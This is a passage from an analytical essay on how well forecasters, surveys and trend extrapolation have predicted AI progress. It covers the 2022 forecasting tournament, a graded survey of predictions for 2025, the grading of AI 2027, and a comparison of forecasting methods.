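The Forecasting Research Institute gave forecasters more time and better incentives. Its 2022 tournament brought together 89 experts on AI and other risks and 80 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes how they worked in teams for four months and wrote out their reasons. They made the last changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

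The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the first results, for 38 of the 172 questions. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
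| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, the full set would have been about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so together they provide little more evidence than one result would.

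The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies, so a general habit of caution would not explain why they underestimated it in others. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The group median was much better than the typical individual but still did not beat trend extrapolation. This is the most direct comparison of judgement and extrapolation available, but the Forecasting Research Institute attributes part of the result to questions about unlikely events and slow-moving quantities.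 The published comparison also pools all subjects, so it does not show how well a trend line would have predicted the four AI results.

Questions about AI may be unusually hard to forecast. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat Laplace's rule of succession by 1.25 points on a scoring scale overall, but by only 0.88 on the AI questions. However, these particular AI questions may just have been harder than the others.

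It is too early to score the tournament's longer forecasts. The median superforecaster expected an advanced AI system, defined by four tests that include a two-hour Turing test, by 2060, while the median expert expected it by 2046. The superforecasters put the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by 2030 that AGI exists at 1%. The AI experts put it at 9%, but only five of them answered. Hadshar also found inconsistencies in the forecasts. In a later questionnaire, which defined AGI more strictly, the superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%.

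The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risk. The superforecasters' errors about benchmarks therefore don't refute their date of 2060. But the errors are a reason to give that date less weight, because the speed of AI surprised the superforecasters four times and they have probably misjudged it.

No one can yet score the AGI forecasts of the institute's 2026 expert panel either, and the earlier question about a scenario of rapid progress will not resolve until 2030.

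### Forecasts made one year ahead

Forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI graded a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. The organisers recruited most of them through social media and an AI newsletter, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so the group was unusually optimistic about progress.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
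|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

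On all six measures, the median forecast was much closer to the actual result than the starting value was. OpenAI's o3 model raised several of the scores while the survey was open, including FrontierMath to 24% and SWE-bench Verified to 71.7%, but the forecasts were still more accurate than assuming no change from those higher scores. The RE-Bench result covers only five of its seven tasks.

Forecasters made their largest benchmark error on Cybench, partly because they neglected the trend. Several of those who explained their forecasts had argued that the test was hard instead of extending its past scores. Others had expected companies to hide strong results in cybersecurity.

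The revenue forecast was too low, though, despite the use of extrapolation. Many respondents assumed that revenue would grow two to three times a year. The survey had also given them an outdated figure for OpenAI, but even tripling the correct total at the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, gives only $19.2 billion. That is more than a third below the actual result, because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

Forecasts about the effects of AI were less consistently accurate. The respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so a year of good benchmark forecasts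 could not show which group was right about AGI.

### The grading of AI 2027

The survey used questions chosen to track the kind of future described in AI 2027. The AI Futures Project has also graded AI 2027, its own scenario, and judged events to be nearly on track. This grade covers only the early part of the scenario, because the most dramatic events are set in 2027.

METR's data can be used to check the AI 2027 scenario's starting trend. The scenario's model began with an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes. By March 2026, that horizon would have reached 1.9 hours if it had doubled every 4.5 months from February 2025, or 2.4 hours if each doubling had taken 10% less time than the one before. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of about 4 hours, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime and its latest values are uncertain.

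Time horizons grew faster than either curve. Yet the group's next model predicted a superhuman coder about five years later than the old one had, partly because the old model had overestimated how much AI would speed up research. A model can therefore be too slow in one part and too fast in another, and comparing final dates would hide both errors.

### The record by method

The table brings these forecasts together with some from earlier sections.

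| Forecast | Main method | What it implied | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie's poll, 1972 | Judgement | Human-level AI in 2022 | Too early on most definitions |
| Chess experts, 1989 | Judgement | For two thirds, a computer champion after 1997 or never | Too late |
| Kurzweil on chess, 1990 | Trend | A computer champion in the late 1990s | Very close |
| Hanson's survey, 2012–2017 | Judged progress at a constant rate | Language 15% to 33% of the way to human level in 2026 | Far too slow |
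| Muehlhauser, 2015 | List of missing abilities | No high-level machine intelligence within ten years | Right on most definitions |
| Survey of researchers, 2016 | Judgement | Dates for 32 milestones | Balanced until 2023, then far too late in mathematics |
| Cotra, 2020 | Trends and components | Algorithms improving by a third a year | Too slow, but spending and hardware prices close |
| Survey of researchers, 2022 | Judgement | Dates for the same milestones | Too late on all nine reached by 2023 |
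| Tournament, 2022 | Judgement in teams | Low chances for four AI results | Too slow on all four |
| Voss and Jovanović, 2023 | List of missing abilities | Language models unable to reason robustly | Too pessimistic for problems in words |
| Survey for 2025 | Judgement and trends | Scores on five benchmarks | Three too low, two of them slightly, one too high and one exact to within a point |
| METR's slow trend, early 2025 | Trend | A 50% horizon of 3.4 hours in February 2026 | Too slow, at about 12 hours |
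| AI 2027's horizon curves, 2025 | Trends and components | An 80% horizon of about 2 hours in March 2026 | Too slow, at about 4 hours |

Short-range extrapolation has a good record, but it has predicted the direction of trends better than their slope. It often underestimates a series that is speeding up. Extrapolation underestimated both revenue and METR's time horizons. The underestimate was most severe for Hanson's subfields, where he extended a constant rate of progress for centuries.

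Unaided judgement has been the least accurate way to forecast AI, particularly since 2022. For other technologies, Muehlhauser cites a large 2012 review by Carie Mullins, which found that forecasts based on measured trends were usually more accurate than expert judgement or any other method. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) also concluded that models do better than expert judgement, but they studied only five cases and had chosen famous ones.

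People who forecast from lists of obstacles were repeatedly too pessimistic about single items, such as reasoning and planning, but it is too early to say whether they were too pessimistic about AGI itself. In 2015 Muehlhauser used such a list to argue only that high-level machine intelligence would not arrive within ten years, and he was right unless one defines it generously. He illustrated the method with the example of someone who thinks it is at least 20 years away because hierarchical planning and long-term memory are missing, a forecast that can't be confirmed until 2035.

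There is too little evidence to judge how well mixed methods work. Cotra's model and AI 2027 are the two prominent examples, and the events they forecast have not happened. Both contained a serious error in one component. The survey for 2025 suggests that people forecast well when they combine a trend with knowledge of what companies are working on, but it covered only one year and a self-selected group.

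It is also unclear how much forecasters rely on the methods they describe. Muehlhauser sometimes persuaded people to change part of their argument, such as how they extrapolated from decades in which AI received little investment. Their forecast dates rarely changed, and he suspected that his own might not either. If forecasters' dates do not depend on their arguments, an accurate date is only weak evidence that the argument given for it was sound.

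Nearly all the scored forecasts since 2022 also cover the same few years of rapid progress in language models. Anyone who tended to expect fast progress in that period would look skilled, whatever their method, just as a sceptic would have in the two decades after Michie's poll.
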